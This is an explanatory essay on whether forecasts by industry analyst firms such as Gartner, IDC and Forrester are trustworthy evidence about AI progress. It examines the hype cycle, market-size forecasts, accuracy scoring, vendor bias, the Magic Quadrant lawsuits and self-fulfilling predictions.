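# How reliable industry analyst forecasts are as evidence about AI progress

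## What analyst firms publish and how their forecasts can be scored

Analyst firms, among the best known of which are Gartner, IDC (International Data Corporation) and Forrester, sell research and advice on technology markets to businesses that buy technology, vendors and the vendors' investors. They publish forecasts of when companies will adopt a technology, how much they will spend on it and what will have happened to it by a given year. Many of these forecasts now concern artificial intelligence, and people often cite them as evidence in arguments about the speed of AI progress. Their usefulness as evidence depends partly on how accurate past forecasts were and partly on how closely the quantity being forecast is related to AI progress.

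### The firms and their customers

Gideon Gartner, a former IBM employee, founded Gartner with David Stein in 1979 to sell research on the computer industry to companies that bought and sold computers. Gartner now reports more than 13,000 client enterprises in about 90 countries and revenue of $6.5 billion, which includes conferences and consulting as well as research. *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, a University of Edinburgh Business School page introducing a 2016 book by Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, describes a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms, with Gartner the clear leader.

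Clients pay for written reports and for time with the analysts who write them. The analysts learn from those conversations and from vendors who brief them on coming products. Gartner says in a note attached to its *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) that its guidance draws on more than 2,400 experts, 510,000 client interactions and 23,000 vendor briefings. Few outsiders have as much contact with people who hold technology budgets. Gartner also warns in the note that its publications consist of opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact", but people who quote its numbers elsewhere tend to omit this warning.

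Figures from analyst reports spread easily because the firms publish some of them in free press releases, and a percentage and a year make a headline. On 25 June 2025, for example, Reuters' *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be scrapped by 2027* (2025) reported a Gartner prediction about AI agents, systems that can pursue a goal and take actions on their own. It also reported Gartner's estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling such agents were genuine.

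Forecasts also spread through company plans. Gartner says that clients use its market forecasts to check their own internal forecasts and validate business plans, so an analyst firm's figure can end up in a budget whose readers never see the original. A former Lancaster University manager, who reviewed Pollock and Williams's book for the London School of Economics, had sat through several IT projects at Lancaster before realising that the "Gartner" whose suggestions kept coming up was a consultancy and not a colleague. People arguing about AI probably use the same numbers because they are public and dated, and often nobody else has offered a figure for the same thing.

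### The hype cycle

Gartner's best-known product is the hype cycle, a chart of how expectations about a technology rise, fall and recover. Jackie Fenn, an analyst new to the firm, introduced it in 1995 in a report that the blogger David Gerard identifies as "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". Gerard traces the curve to an earlier graph by Howard Fosdick, who did not assume every technology would follow it. Fenn meant the report as a one-off, but clients kept asking for updates, and Gartner now publishes more than a hundred of these charts and revises each one annually.

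*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes the curve's five stages. At the technology trigger, which Gartner now calls the innovation trigger, a breakthrough or public demonstration draws attention, though usually only laboratory prototypes exist. Expensive first-generation products, press coverage and many start-ups follow, until the technology reaches the peak of inflated expectations. Then the products disappoint. In the trough of disillusionment, some vendors fail or merge while others keep improving their products. Better products and practical experience move the technology up the slope of enlightenment, where adoption may start well below 5% of potential users, and on to the plateau of productivity, where mainstream adoption begins.

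Fenn built the hype curve by adding two curves together. One is a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which climbs on publicity and collapses when early users report problems. The other is an S-shaped curve of maturity, in which performance improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The bell dominates the sum early on, and the S-curve later produces the gentle second climb. The first peak therefore reflects very little about the technology itself. Linden and Fenn write that at the peak there is almost no adoption and that products, if there are any, perform poorly. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, observe that most of the hype curve comes before the standard adoption curve begins. They also complain that the hype curve's vertical axis has never had a settled meaning. Linden and Fenn labelled it "visibility", Gartner now labels it "expectations",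 and neither has an agreed unit.

A technology's placement is the stage where a given year's chart puts it, and analysts decide it by discussion and consensus. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, they look at stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries. Linden and Fenn add that hype matters more than maturity for placements early in the curve, and less for later ones. A technology can also have two placements at once. In 2003, Linden and Fenn thought speech recognition was on the slope in call centres but still in the trough on desktop computers.

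A placement on its own has no date, so it is hard to call it wrong. The years-to-plateau estimate printed with each placement makes the chart a forecast. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) sorts its entries into four bands: less than 2 years, 2 to 5, 5 to 10, and more than 10. It defines the start of the plateau as the point when roughly 20% of the technology's target audience has adopted it or is adopting it. In 2003 Linden and Fenn had put the threshold at about 30%. The difference matters when comparing old charts with new ones, because a forecast could be on time by one definition and late by the other. If adoption follows a standard logistic S-curve and takes four years to go from 5% to 20%, it needs almost another year and a half to reach 30%.

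Gartner and its analysts have also given quite different figures for how long a technology takes to pass through the hype cycle. Linden and Fenn thought five to eight years was normal, with two to four years for fast technologies and one or two decades for slow ones, including artificial intelligence. Gartner now says most technologies take three to five years. Mark Raskino, Fenn's co-author on a later book about the hype cycle, told The Irish Times that they take anywhere from 10 to 30 years. Some of the variation may come from measuring from different starting points, but it leaves the typical duration unclear.

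The chart's use has also changed. Fenn first offered it as a warning to buyers. According to *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of an academic book on the subject, it later became a tool for timing investments, so a placement in the trough could count as a reason to buy. This use requires much more accurate placements, because if half of them were off by several years, that would undermine advice on timing but not necessarily a general warning about hype.

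### Market-size forecasts

A market-size forecast projects total spending, revenue or units sold for a defined market in a future year. Gartner builds each forecast from a model of the market and assumptions about what drives it. Its analysts draw these assumptions from surveys, client enquiries and industry contacts. A standard Gartner forecast covers two years of history and five years of projections, broken down by market, region and industry.

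Readers usually meet only the headline, which has the form "a market worth so much by such a year, growing at so many percent". Three choices lie behind it. The scope is the list of things that count as part of the market. For AI, it might be software alone, or it might extend to chips, servers, consulting and any phone with an AI feature. The base year is the last year for which the firm has an actual or estimated figure. The compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly rate that would carry the base figure to the forecast one:

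forecast = base × (1 + growth rate)^years

A hypothetical market worth $20 billion in the base year would reach about $74 billion after five years at 30% annual growth, but about $50 billion at 20%. Overestimating annual growth by ten percentage points would therefore overstate the market's final size by nearly half. A change of scope can distort a projection as much without any forecasting error. If next year's edition also counts servers and the base figure rises to $30 billion, the five-year projection at the same 30% growth rises to about $111 billion.

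Firms reissue these forecasts regularly, and each edition is called a vintage. With a five-year horizon, forecasts of 2030 spending will appear in the vintages of 2025, 2026, 2027 and so on. The last will be the most accurate because most of what determines 2030 spending will already have happened. A fair test therefore chooses the vintage in advance, compares forecasts made the same number of years ahead, and measures the outcome using the original forecast's scope. The third condition is often the hardest to meet, since a firm that redefines a market usually has no reason to keep measuring the old one.

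### Dated predictions

The third product is a prediction that a specific event will happen by a specific year, often with a percentage. One example is the prediction in the Reuters story that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear business value. Gartner (2026) repeated it on 1 October 2026 with the same percentage and deadline, and listed inadequate risk controls among the reasons.

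The prediction that more than 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled has a firm deadline, but it will still be awkward to check. There is no public register of these projects, so someone would have to survey companies and decide what counts as a project, whether an abandoned pilot is a cancellation, and whether to include projects that began after the prediction. "More than 40%" also covers everything up to 100%, so a prediction of this kind can come true while giving a poor idea of the actual share.

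### Four measures

*Timing error* is the number of years between the forecast date and the date of the event, and it is positive when the event is late. If Gartner expected a technology to reach the plateau in 2020 and it got there in 2024, the timing error is plus four years. For a band, the natural rule is to count from the nearest edge. An estimate of 2 to 5 years made in June 2024 covers June 2026 to June 2029, so arrival in June 2031 would be two years late. The top band has no end date, so it can be wrong only if the technology arrives early.

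Some technologies never arrive, which makes forecasts harder to score. Linden and Fenn write that a technology can leave the curve because rivals make it obsolete, other products absorb it, or it works but few people want it. Gartner's 2024 AI chart dropped AI maker and teaching kits for lack of hype and folded operational AI systems into another entry. Leaving such cases out because they have no arrival date will make the forecasts look better than they were. If the deadline has passed and the technology hasn't arrived, the case should still be counted, with the error so far treated as a minimum.

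*Magnitude error* is the ratio of forecast to outcome, usually taken as a logarithm. Suppose a firm forecasts a market of 100 and the outcome is 50, and then forecasts 50 for another market where the outcome is 100. Each forecast is wrong by a factor of two. In percentages the errors are +100% and −50%, which average +25%, as though the firm leaned towards optimism. With natural logarithms they are

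ln(100/50) = +0.69 and ln(50/100) = −0.69

and they cancel exactly, as they should.

*Bias* is the average error with its sign left on. In this example it is zero, even though every forecast was off by at least a factor of two. Averaging the errors with their signs removed reveals these misses, and again gives 0.69. A reader can correct for a steady bias. If a firm's five-year forecasts reliably come out 50% too high, dividing them by 1.5 removes most of the error. When the errors scatter in both directions, no such correction is possible, and the only sensible response is to put wide margins around the number.

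A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind happen, and it determines the score a forecaster could reach without special knowledge. If companies ordinarily cancel 40% of new software projects within a couple of years, Gartner's prediction about agents amounts to saying that agent projects will fare like other software projects, and the firm would deserve little credit for being right. A forecast is easier to score when it states a starting value. Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in August 2025. A forecaster without special knowledge might predict that the share would stay the same or grow at its recent pace, and a rise of at least eightfold in sixteen months is a bold departure from the first of those. For market sizes, the equivalent is to extend last year's growth rate and check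 whether the analysts' forecast was more accurate.

### Capability, adoption and spending

A forecast can do well on all four measures and still be poor evidence about AI progress, because "progress" may refer to any of three quantities. Capability is what AI systems can do, measured, for example, by how hard the problems they solve are. Adoption is how widely people and organisations use them. Spending is how much buyers pay for them.

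Spending, adoption and capability influence one another but can diverge for years. If the price of a unit of AI work halves while use grows by 50%, spending falls by a quarter. Companies can also pay for data centres well before anyone uses the services that run in them. Adoption can rise while capability stays the same, as more firms start using existing tools. Capability may also be just as far ahead of adoption. Gartner reported in October 2026 that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, though more than 60% expected to within two years. That 17% is a rather crude measure of adoption, since an organisation with one agent in one department counts the same as one that depends on agents for most of its work.

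Market-size forecasts address only spending. Dated predictions can address any of the three, though both Gartner examples above concern adoption. The hype cycle is harder to classify. Gartner says the chart represents "the maturity and adoption of technologies and applications", but the height of its curve shows expectations, and its years-to-plateau estimates concern adoption. When the Gartner analyst Afraz Jaffri was asked in MarTech's *What does the future hold for genAI* what such estimates for generative AI rested on, he pointed to when real adoption would be visible. Capability affects the chart only indirectly, through the analysts' sense of how mature a technology is.

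Readers can easily mistake an adoption estimate for a capability forecast when an entry's name sounds like a capability. Gartner's 2024 AI chart puts artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, at more than 10 years. By the chart's definition, that is an estimate of when about a fifth of the target audience will have adopted it or begun to. Someone who expected the first such system in 2030, and thought companies would need five years to take it up, could agree with that estimate.

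## The case that analyst forecasts are informative

Defenders of analyst forecasts point mainly to the firms' contact with both buyers and vendors. Gartner says this contact gives its clients a picture of supply and demand that they can't get elsewhere. The largest firms also have the staff to keep up these contacts; IDC (2024), for example, reports more than 1,300 analysts worldwide.

### What the firms can see

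The argument from access is most convincing for near-term forecasts. A company that intends to buy servers next spring has probably budgeted for them by the autumn, and may have asked an analyst which ones to choose. The vendor has an order book. An analyst who talks to enough buyers and vendors can therefore know a fair amount about next year's spending. There are no budgets or orders yet for five years out, so the same contacts help much less with forecasts that long.

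Firms also count what vendors sell. IDC's quarterly tracker of wearable devices put shipments at 80 million units in 2015 and forecast 214.6 million for 2019. *Prediction affliction* (Hartstein, 2016) reports that analysts distinguish forecasts like this from predictions. They say a forecast starts from hard data such as revenue or shipments, while a prediction describes an idea or trend that has some probability of happening. On this view, a few silly predictions needn't discredit a firm's market forecasts.

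Regular surveys of buyers give the firms another source of data and sometimes a clear way to check a prediction. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* reports that 25% of respondents to the firm's 2024 marketing survey chose product-led growth, a strategy of letting the product win customers, as their most important priority. Forrester predicted that the share of enterprises betting on it would fall below 20%, and in the 2025 survey the share was 13%.

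Defenders also point out that Gartner's clients see the main assumptions behind a market forecast and its quarterly figures. A client who disagrees with the assumed chip price, for example, can change it and keep the other assumptions. If sales fall short for two quarters in a row, the client can see that the forecast is going wrong long before its final year, and Gartner can correct it in the next update.

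The firms also say they check their analysts' work. Gartner told Tech Monitor that its analysts go through rigorous peer review. Renee Murphy, a Forrester analyst, told the same publication that Forrester holds a post-mortem on its predictions every year, and that groups forecast better than individuals. But she said analysts predicting their own market are "pretty much left alone", so it's unclear how many people contribute to a typical prediction.

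Some of the resulting forecasts were accurate. Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* compared predictions from the early and mid-1990s with the state of the industry in 1998. In 1996 Gartner had told clients that few office workers would want network computers, cheap desktop machines that relied on a central server. Oracle was promoting them heavily, but by 1998 its chief executive, Larry Ellison, had conceded that they hadn't taken off. Phil Hassey, who ran the analyst firm CapioIT, told Hartstein that analysts also generally got the adoption of cloud computing right, although several leading analysts backed Microsoft's service over Amazon's.

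### The modest version

Many defenders claim less than this. Murphy says no chief information officer should rely on analysts' predictions alone. Gartner calls a dated prediction a "strategic planning assumption" (SPA). In *100 Data & Analytics Predictions Through 2026*, Duncan (2022) told a Gartner webinar that "the point of an SPA is not to be right!" He wanted clients to use the predictions to provoke thought and to test their own strategies. He also advised them to watch for early signs that a prediction was coming true or failing, and to treat longer-range predictions as less likely to come true.

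A forecast can be useful in this way without being accurate. If a company's plan assumes that a market will grow by 10% a year and Gartner forecasts 25%, somebody at the company has to explain the difference, and may find a mistake in the plan. But an invented number could prompt the same check. Someone who cites a forecast as evidence about AI needs it to be right, or at least wrong by a known amount, so this defence doesn't help them much. Duncan's audience poll suggests that Gartner knows people also cite its predictions as evidence, since one of the possible answers was that they used them as "quotable quotes" to make a business case more credible.

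Another modest claim is that the forecasts work best in mature markets. Computerworld rated the leading firms' work on mainframes and storage as generally outstanding, and their work in new or fast-changing areas as less impressive. In server software, for instance, IDC expected shipments of Novell's NetWare to grow by 25% in 1997, but they fell by 9.4%. This pattern makes sense because mature markets have long sales histories and customers who replace equipment fairly regularly. But extending last year's growth rate also works well in those markets, so accurate forecasts there are weak evidence that the analysts added anything. AI over the past few years looks much more like the fast-changing areas.

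### The firms' scores for themselves

In 1997 Gartner reviewed 400 planning assumptions from 1992 and judged 71% of them accurate. Computerworld reported the result of this internal study, which is still one of the largest reviews of its kind. With 400 assumptions, chance alone would move the score by only four or five percentage points either way. The differences between fields are less certain. Platforms and operating systems scored highest at 73%, and enterprise applications and application development scored lowest at 68%. If each field had 100 assumptions, the standard error of the difference between two fields would be more than six points, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

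Nucleus Research, a smaller rival, reports a much higher score. Campbell (2015), in *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, wrote that 94.2% of the firm's 120 predictions over 12 years were accurate, which works out at 113. He didn't list the predictions or explain how he judged them.

The consultancy Deloitte grades its own annual technology predictions and gives partial credit. According to ITBusiness.ca's *Deloitte gives itself an ‘A’ for 2015 predictions*, it scored itself above 80% for each year from 2011 to 2013 and 79% for 2014, and expected more than 86% for 2015. Duncan Stewart, a co-author of the 2015 predictions, blamed the 2014 dip on a single forecast about online doctor's visits, which earned about one point out of ten. Deloitte made 13 predictions for 2015. On a list of that length, one such failure lowers the overall score by about seven percentage points, so a year-to-year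 change is weak evidence of whether the forecasters improved.

Other firms review only some of their predictions. CCS Insight made 80 in late 2016. In *Looking Back at Our Predictions for 2017* (2018), it counted 10 that had come true and 5 that were wide of the mark. That is a hit rate of 67%, but it excludes the other 65, some of which probably weren't due yet. This is a problem because a firm can count a success as soon as it happens but can always give a failure more time. CCS Insight conceded that it had been wrong to expect Microsoft to offer its Surface leasing scheme to consumers in 2017, but added that this might still happen within two years.

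Forrester reviews selected predictions every autumn but gives no overall score. In *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2021?*, Forrester said it "got it mostly right" and described four hits and four misses. The 2025 review has four hits and two misses. Forrester grades its full list of cloud computing predictions, with less favorable results. In *Scoring Our 2025 Cloud Predictions*, it counts two as spot-on, one as early, and two as not fully coming to pass. Five predictions are too few to estimate an accuracy rate, but readers can at least see how many Forrester made.

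Campbell complained in 2015 that he had yet to see a track record from Gartner, IDC or Forrester. Forrester's reviews partly address this complaint. Gartner and IDC don't appear to publish regular scores, even though people quote their numbers most. The scores above don't cover hype-cycle placements, and they mostly concern predictions rather than the data-based market forecasts that defenders say deserve more trust. The claim that access to shipment data makes forecasts more reliable therefore needs separate evidence.

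### Who decides what counts as a hit

In all of these reviews Forrester scored its own predictions, and some of the scoring was generous. For 2021, it predicted that spending on loyalty and retention marketing would rise by 30%. It counted this as correct because brands were investing in loyalty programmes, but gave no figure for spending. For 2025, it predicted that three out of four companies building ambitious AI agent systems on their own would fail. Its evidence was that most agents in use ran on vendors' platforms, plus an MIT report that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI. Neither gives a failure rate for companies that built their own agents. In place of one, Forrester used its own estimate that returns on agents were about as bad.

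CCS Insight counted another prediction as correct too early. In July 2018, it listed among its correct predictions that cars with no human driver would remain a research project until at least 2025. But Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020.

Forecasters can be hard on themselves as well. Deloitte predicted that 5% of people with suitable phones would use them for monthly in-store payments by the end of 2015. Stewart put the real figure at 3% or 4% and said, "We were wrong." Another judge might have called the forecast close. Using an outside judge wouldn't end every disagreement, but that judge would have less reason to decide doubtful cases in the firm's favour.

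Many predictions are worded in ways that make them hard to judge. Computerworld's journalists found it hard to call many of them clear failures or successes. They noted that the firms predicted a continued drop in market share for token ring, an office networking technology, but never declared it a dead end. Duncan's list from 2022 includes the prediction that chief data officers who adopt a certain style of collaboration will "significantly outperform their peers" by 2025. Another entry, from a series that Gartner labels unconventional thinking, begins "Through forever" and so has no deadline.

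Gartner's recent AI predictions also mix vague claims with checkable ones. Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2028 organisations using multiple AI agents for 80% of their customer-facing processes "will dominate", but didn't say what they would dominate or how to measure it. Its prediction of more than 2,000 "death by AI" legal claims by the end of 2026 is much easier to check, because someone could count them in court records, though two people counting might disagree about which deaths to attribute to AI.

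### How 71% can mean skill or the lack of it

Suppose that two firms each make 100 clear predictions and that an honest outsider finds 71 of each firm's predictions correct. One firm mostly predicts that growing markets will keep growing. Events of that kind happen 80% of the time, so anyone who simply assumed that trends would continue would have got 80 right. The other firm predicts upsets of a kind that happen only 20% of the time. A simple measure of skill is the share of the possible improvement over the base rate that a firm achieved:

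skill = (hit rate − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who only matches the base rate scores 0. The firm that predicted continued growth scores

(0.71 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.45

and the firm that predicted upsets scores

(0.71 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.64

Clients of the firm that predicted growth would have gotten better forecasts by extending the trends themselves, while the other firm showed remarkable foresight. Computerworld doesn't report a base rate for Gartner's 400 assumptions, so the 71% could reflect forecasting worse than trend extension, remarkable foresight, or anything in between.

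An average can also hide poor performance on the predictions that matter most. A score of 71% means that 284 of the 400 assumptions came true. If 240 of the 400 restated strong existing trends and 95% of those (228) came true, then only 56 (35%) of the other 160 did, and those 160 are where a client would most have needed help.

Some correct published forecasts look like trend extrapolation. Forrester called it "a bold call" to predict that Starlink, the satellite internet service, would double its subscribers in 2025. Starlink had done so by early June. But Forrester also mentions that subscribers had doubled the year before, so a forecaster who knew only that growth rate would have made the same prediction.

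For the same reason, Nucleus's 94.2% alone doesn't show that Nucleus forecasts better than Gartner. Forrester's *Revisiting Our 2025 Cloud Predictions* concedes that analysts who get everything right have either played it safe or made statements that are hard to verify. To rule this out, a firm could ask people who follow technology but have no access to its research to judge, before the deadlines, whether its predictions will come true. If they do about as well as the firm, its contacts and surveys haven't added much to its predictions.

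Gartner used to print a probability, such as 0.7 or 0.8, beside many of its planning assumptions. These probabilities make it possible to test calibration, such as whether about 80% of the statements given a probability of 0.8 came true. Computerworld's account of the 1997 study doesn't break down the results by stated probability, and nobody appears to have published such a breakdown since. A hit rate of 71% is almost exactly what Gartner should have expected if its average stated probability was 0.7, but it means Gartner was overconfident by 14 points if the average was 0.85.

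Good calibration still wouldn't prove skill, because a forecaster can achieve it by giving every event its base rate. A skilled forecaster also has to distinguish events that are more likely than usual from those that are less likely. Duncan's 2022 list doesn't include probabilities, so testing either ability would require guessing how confident Gartner was in each prediction.

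## The case that analyst forecasts are biased or self-fulfilling

The vendors that analyst firms talk to are also their customers. Defenders count this contact as an advantage, but critics say the commercial relationship gives the firms a reason to publish large numbers about growing markets, and that vendors' hopes influence the forecasts. Sociologists who have studied Gartner argue separately that forecasts affect how much people invest, and so help create the markets they describe. Such a forecast could turn out accurate even if the analyst had no insight, whereas commercial bias would usually make a forecast too high.

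### What vendors pay for

According to Gartner's *2024 Annual Report*, technology vendors account for "a little under one quarter" of the company's contract value, which measures clients' research subscriptions. Total contract value was $5.3 billion, so the vendors' share was somewhat less than $1.3 billion. Vendors also buy exhibition space at Gartner's conferences, which brought in $583 million that year.

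Gartner points out in *Independence and Objectivity* that most of its revenue still comes from organisations that use technology. It also says that its analysts can't own shares in companies they cover, that an ombuds office protects them from outside pressure, and that it has no vested interest in whether a particular technology succeeds. Tony Friscia, president of the smaller analyst firm AMR Research, told Koch in 2001, in *Why corporations pay technology analysts $15 billion a year*, that no vendor provided even 1% of AMR's revenue, so none had enough influence to sway its analysts. His argument is decent for reports that compare vendors but weaker for market forecasts, because every vendor in a market would like the forecast to be high, and together they may provide a large share of an analyst firm's revenue.

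Gartner also gains when its clients think AI is important. In Gartner's *2025 Annual Report*, its leaders told shareholders that AI "creates a long-term growth runway" because executives will need guidance for many years. In the press release for its IT spending forecast of 3 February, Gartner (2026) called itself "the world authority on AI". But worried clients also buy advice, so the prediction that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects may bring in as much business as a forecast of rapid growth. Gartner's commercial interest therefore doesn't clearly bias its forecasts upward.

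The firms' interest in press coverage doesn't clearly favour high numbers either. Bill Wohl of the software company SAP told Koch that Forrester's analysts, who could earn bonuses for press visibility, might be controversial on purpose. Mary Modahl, Forrester's head of marketing, called this "sour grapes" and said visibility counted for much less than the quality of research. The quarrel began with a Forrester analyst's pessimistic prediction in April 1996 that the technology behind SAP's main product would be obsolete by 2000. SAP's shares fell 9% in two days. If press coverage does influence analysts, it probably makes their predictions bolder in both directions, which would increase the size of their errors more than their bias.

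Vendors also have some control over which forecasts the public sees. According to Forrester's annual report for 2024, reprints made up 15% of its research contract value. Reprints are licensed copies of reports that vendors commonly hand out as marketing. Few vendors would pay to distribute a forecast that their market will shrink. So even if a firm's forecasts were right on average, the ones that circulated most widely would tend to be too high.

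People who quote forecasts can also choose the one that suits them. During the dot-com boom, Giga forecast that online trade between businesses would reach $4.4 trillion by 2004, while Gartner forecast $7.29 trillion, according to Information Age's *The Tech Sector Analysts*. A start-up looking for investors could quote Gartner's figure, which was two thirds larger. The market-research blog Research Rockstar tells buyers to decide whether they want a forecast for "PR sound bite purposes" or for planning, and says that rigour is optional in the first case. Anyone who sees an AI forecast in a company's presentation should therefore check what other analyst firms forecast for the same market.

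### Hopes as data

Some of the sharpest criticism of how analysts make forecasts comes from people who used to work at the firms. Duncan Chapple, a specialist in vendors' relations with analysts, collects several of these criticisms in *IT market forecasting is dangerously broken*. He writes that most firms use buyers' statements about what they expect to spend, which he compares to his own predictions of how often he will go to the gym next month. He says other firms take private hints from optimistic vendors.

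Chapple's evidence comes from Chad Huston, a former IDC employee who specialised in forecasting IT services markets. Huston sorted IT services companies into ten groups using their financial reports. No group was growing by more than 5% a year, yet some analyst firms forecast about 7% for the whole sector. Over five years, a forecast two percentage points too high would overstate the market's size by about 10%. Companies that don't publish accounts might be growing faster, though they would have to be a large part of the sector to close the gap.

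Michael Dornan, who spent 20 years at Gartner, remembers reviewing a draft that cut a forecast "for the umpteenth consecutive quarter". He suggested leaving out that admission. Repeated cuts are better evidence of bias than one large miss, because a forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be about as likely to raise the next forecast as to cut it. If each direction were equally likely, eight cuts in a row would have a 1 in 256 chance. A client who noticed the pattern could have improved on Gartner's forecast by assuming another cut. But this is one person's memory of one forecast, and he may remember it because it was unusual.

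Forecasts can be biased without anyone being dishonest. Research Rockstar gives the example of analysts who ask PC makers how many machines they expect to ship. A sales manager who hopes for a good year will give a high number, and the forecast will be too high even if the PC maker has never paid the analyst. Analysts could correct for this by checking how far last year's stated plans exceeded last year's spending and discounting this year's plans by the same proportion.

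Richard Stiennon, a former Gartner analyst who now runs a competing business, writes in *Is Industry Analysis Worth It?* (2026) that analysts love "the next new shiny toy". But he also says that analyst firms can wait while markets develop, because few of their clients adopt technology early and the firms get few questions about companies that have just launched. An analyst in this position might overrate a technology that everyone is discussing and still be late to notice one that only start-ups use.

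### The lawsuits over vendor rankings

Two vendors have sued Gartner over its Magic Quadrant, a chart that sorts the vendors in a market by their "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". The first, ZL Technologies, sold email-archiving software and claimed $132 million in damages (Daily Research News Online, *Judge Rules for Gartner in Damages Case*, 2009). Gartner had labelled it a "niche player". ZL argued that buyers would read the label as a warning against buying its products (Research Live, 2010).

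A district judge dismissed the complaint in 2009 and an amended version in 2010. The judge treated Gartner's description of its research as "independent and objective" as puffery, meaning advertising talk too vague to be false (Tushnet, 2009, *software ranking mere opinion not fact*). In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, holding that nobody could prove a placement on the Magic Quadrant true or false. Only one of Gartner's fifteen criteria directly concerned a vendor's products, and the judges saw no sign that Gartner had tested the products.

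NetScout, which sells network monitoring tools, made a more serious allegation. It sued Gartner after Gartner ranked it below some competitors in 2014, claiming that Gartner ran a "pay to play" scheme that gave high ratings to vendors who bought its consulting services. A Connecticut court let the case go ahead in December 2015, as APMdigest reported in *Connecticut Court Issues Decision in Favor of NetScout*. But NetScout's own expert witness couldn't conclude that vendors who spent more on consulting got better ratings, and the trial court ruled for Gartner. The Connecticut Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 2020 on the ground that Gartner's statements were opinions, according to the ruling extract in Penn's *Tort Law Supreme Court Opinion*.

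Gartner (2020) announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research". That goes too far, because an opinion can still be biased. The expert's failure to find a correlation is some evidence against the allegation, though it doesn't rule out a small effect. In Influencer Relations' *Netscout unwisely sues Gartner for "Pay for Play"*, Chapple defends Gartner's analysts but says its salespeople often claim that clients get better placements. In the comments, a former employee who had worked in sales wrote that colleagues did make such claims, while another former employee said Gartner had always forbidden pay for play.

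Both suits concerned rankings of vendors, and neither court considered a forecast. When Gartner ranks one vendor higher, it ranks another lower, and the lower-ranked vendor has a reason to complain or sue. An inflated market forecast, by contrast, pleases every vendor in the market and harms nobody in particular, at least until buyers or investors act on it. Gartner's success in court is therefore very weak evidence about whether its forecasts are too high.

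### How a forecast can help itself come true

The second criticism is that analysts' research helps to shape the markets it describes. The Edinburgh sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams argue this in *The business of expectations* (2010), where they call analyst firms "promissory organisations". They discuss Moore's law as the standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction in technology. In the 1960s Gordon Moore predicted that microchips would keep growing more complex at a steady rate. Chip companies believed him and kept paying for the research that made the prediction come true.

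A market forecast could work in a similar way. Suppose a firm predicts, more or less at random, that buyers will spend $100 billion on some technology in 2030, and that without the forecast they would have spent $50 billion. Vendors put the $100 billion in their pitches, and investors pay for more start-ups and larger sales teams. Finance directors see the same number, assume that competitors will be spending heavily, and approve bigger budgets. When the firm surveys buyers a year later, they report bigger plans, so the next vintage of the forecast appears to have good evidence behind it. If k is the share of the gap that the forecast closes, then

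outcome = baseline + k × (forecast − baseline)

where the baseline is what buyers would have spent anyway. If k is 0.4, spending reaches $70 billion and the forecast is 43% too high, when it would have been 100% too high if nobody had read it. If k is 1, the forecast comes exactly true and the analyst looks brilliant.

When a forecast was far too high, the outcome limits how large k could have been. Baseline spending can't be negative, so k can't be larger than the outcome divided by the forecast. If a market reached only half its forecast size, k was at most 0.5, and probably much lower, since buyers would have spent something without the forecast. With a baseline of $40 billion, a forecast of $100 billion and an outcome of $50 billion, k is about 0.17 (10/60).

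A forecast can also make itself less accurate. Pollock and Williams borrow the term "counter-performativity" from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie for cases where using a theory makes the world fit it less well. For example, if a forecast of high demand attracts too many suppliers, prices may collapse and leave revenue lower than it would have been without the forecast. In the formula, k would be negative.

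Pollock and Williams found that some of Gartner's work had far more influence than the rest, and that its market categories had the most lasting effect. They don't think that any prediction will come true if enough people believe it. In one of their cases, an English council was choosing software to manage its dealings with the public and asked Gartner about the vendor it preferred. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the vendor, and one advised against it. The vendor said its product didn't fit Gartner's categories. Another analyst later met the vendor, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into Gartner's ignorance. The council dropped the vendor anyway, but some of its staff were already campaigning against the vendor, so it's hard to know how much Gartner's advice mattered.

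Categories could also affect market forecasts. Vendors that want to appear in a fashionable category may relabel existing products, which would raise the measured size of the market without anyone spending more.

Pollock and Williams use the term "visions let loose" for predictions that Gartner neither built on nor defended, and these had much less effect. They watched a Gartner analyst review his old predictions in front of more than 200 people. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. When he asked who thought this had happened, very few hands went up, so he asked instead how many campuses had partly online courses. The audience laughed along, and the failed predictions didn't seem to hurt his reputation.

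This suggests that Gartner's dated predictions about AI are unlikely to be self-fulfilling. None of the three cases Pollock and Williams describe involved a market-size forecast, so they don't show how large k might be for one. A firm could measure k by forecasting many markets, publishing a random half of the forecasts, and checking whether the published ones turned out more accurate. Without a test like this, an accurate record could reflect either foresight or influence.

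### Why spending moves more easily than capability

Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009), in *How and Why Theories Matter*, argue that a theory can become self-fulfilling only if people know about it and are able to act on it. Felin and Foss (2009), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, argue that there are important limits on how far a false theory can make itself true. Both papers are about theories in economics and management, but their points apply to forecasts too.

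Spending meets the second condition easily. A company that reads that its competitors will double their AI budgets can decide to double its own. But it can't ensure that an AI system will solve a problem that current methods can't. It can pay for more computing power and researchers, which may well help, but how much they help depends on whether the methods work. Adoption is in between. An employer can buy licences for all its staff because of a forecast, but they'll stop using the software if it isn't useful.

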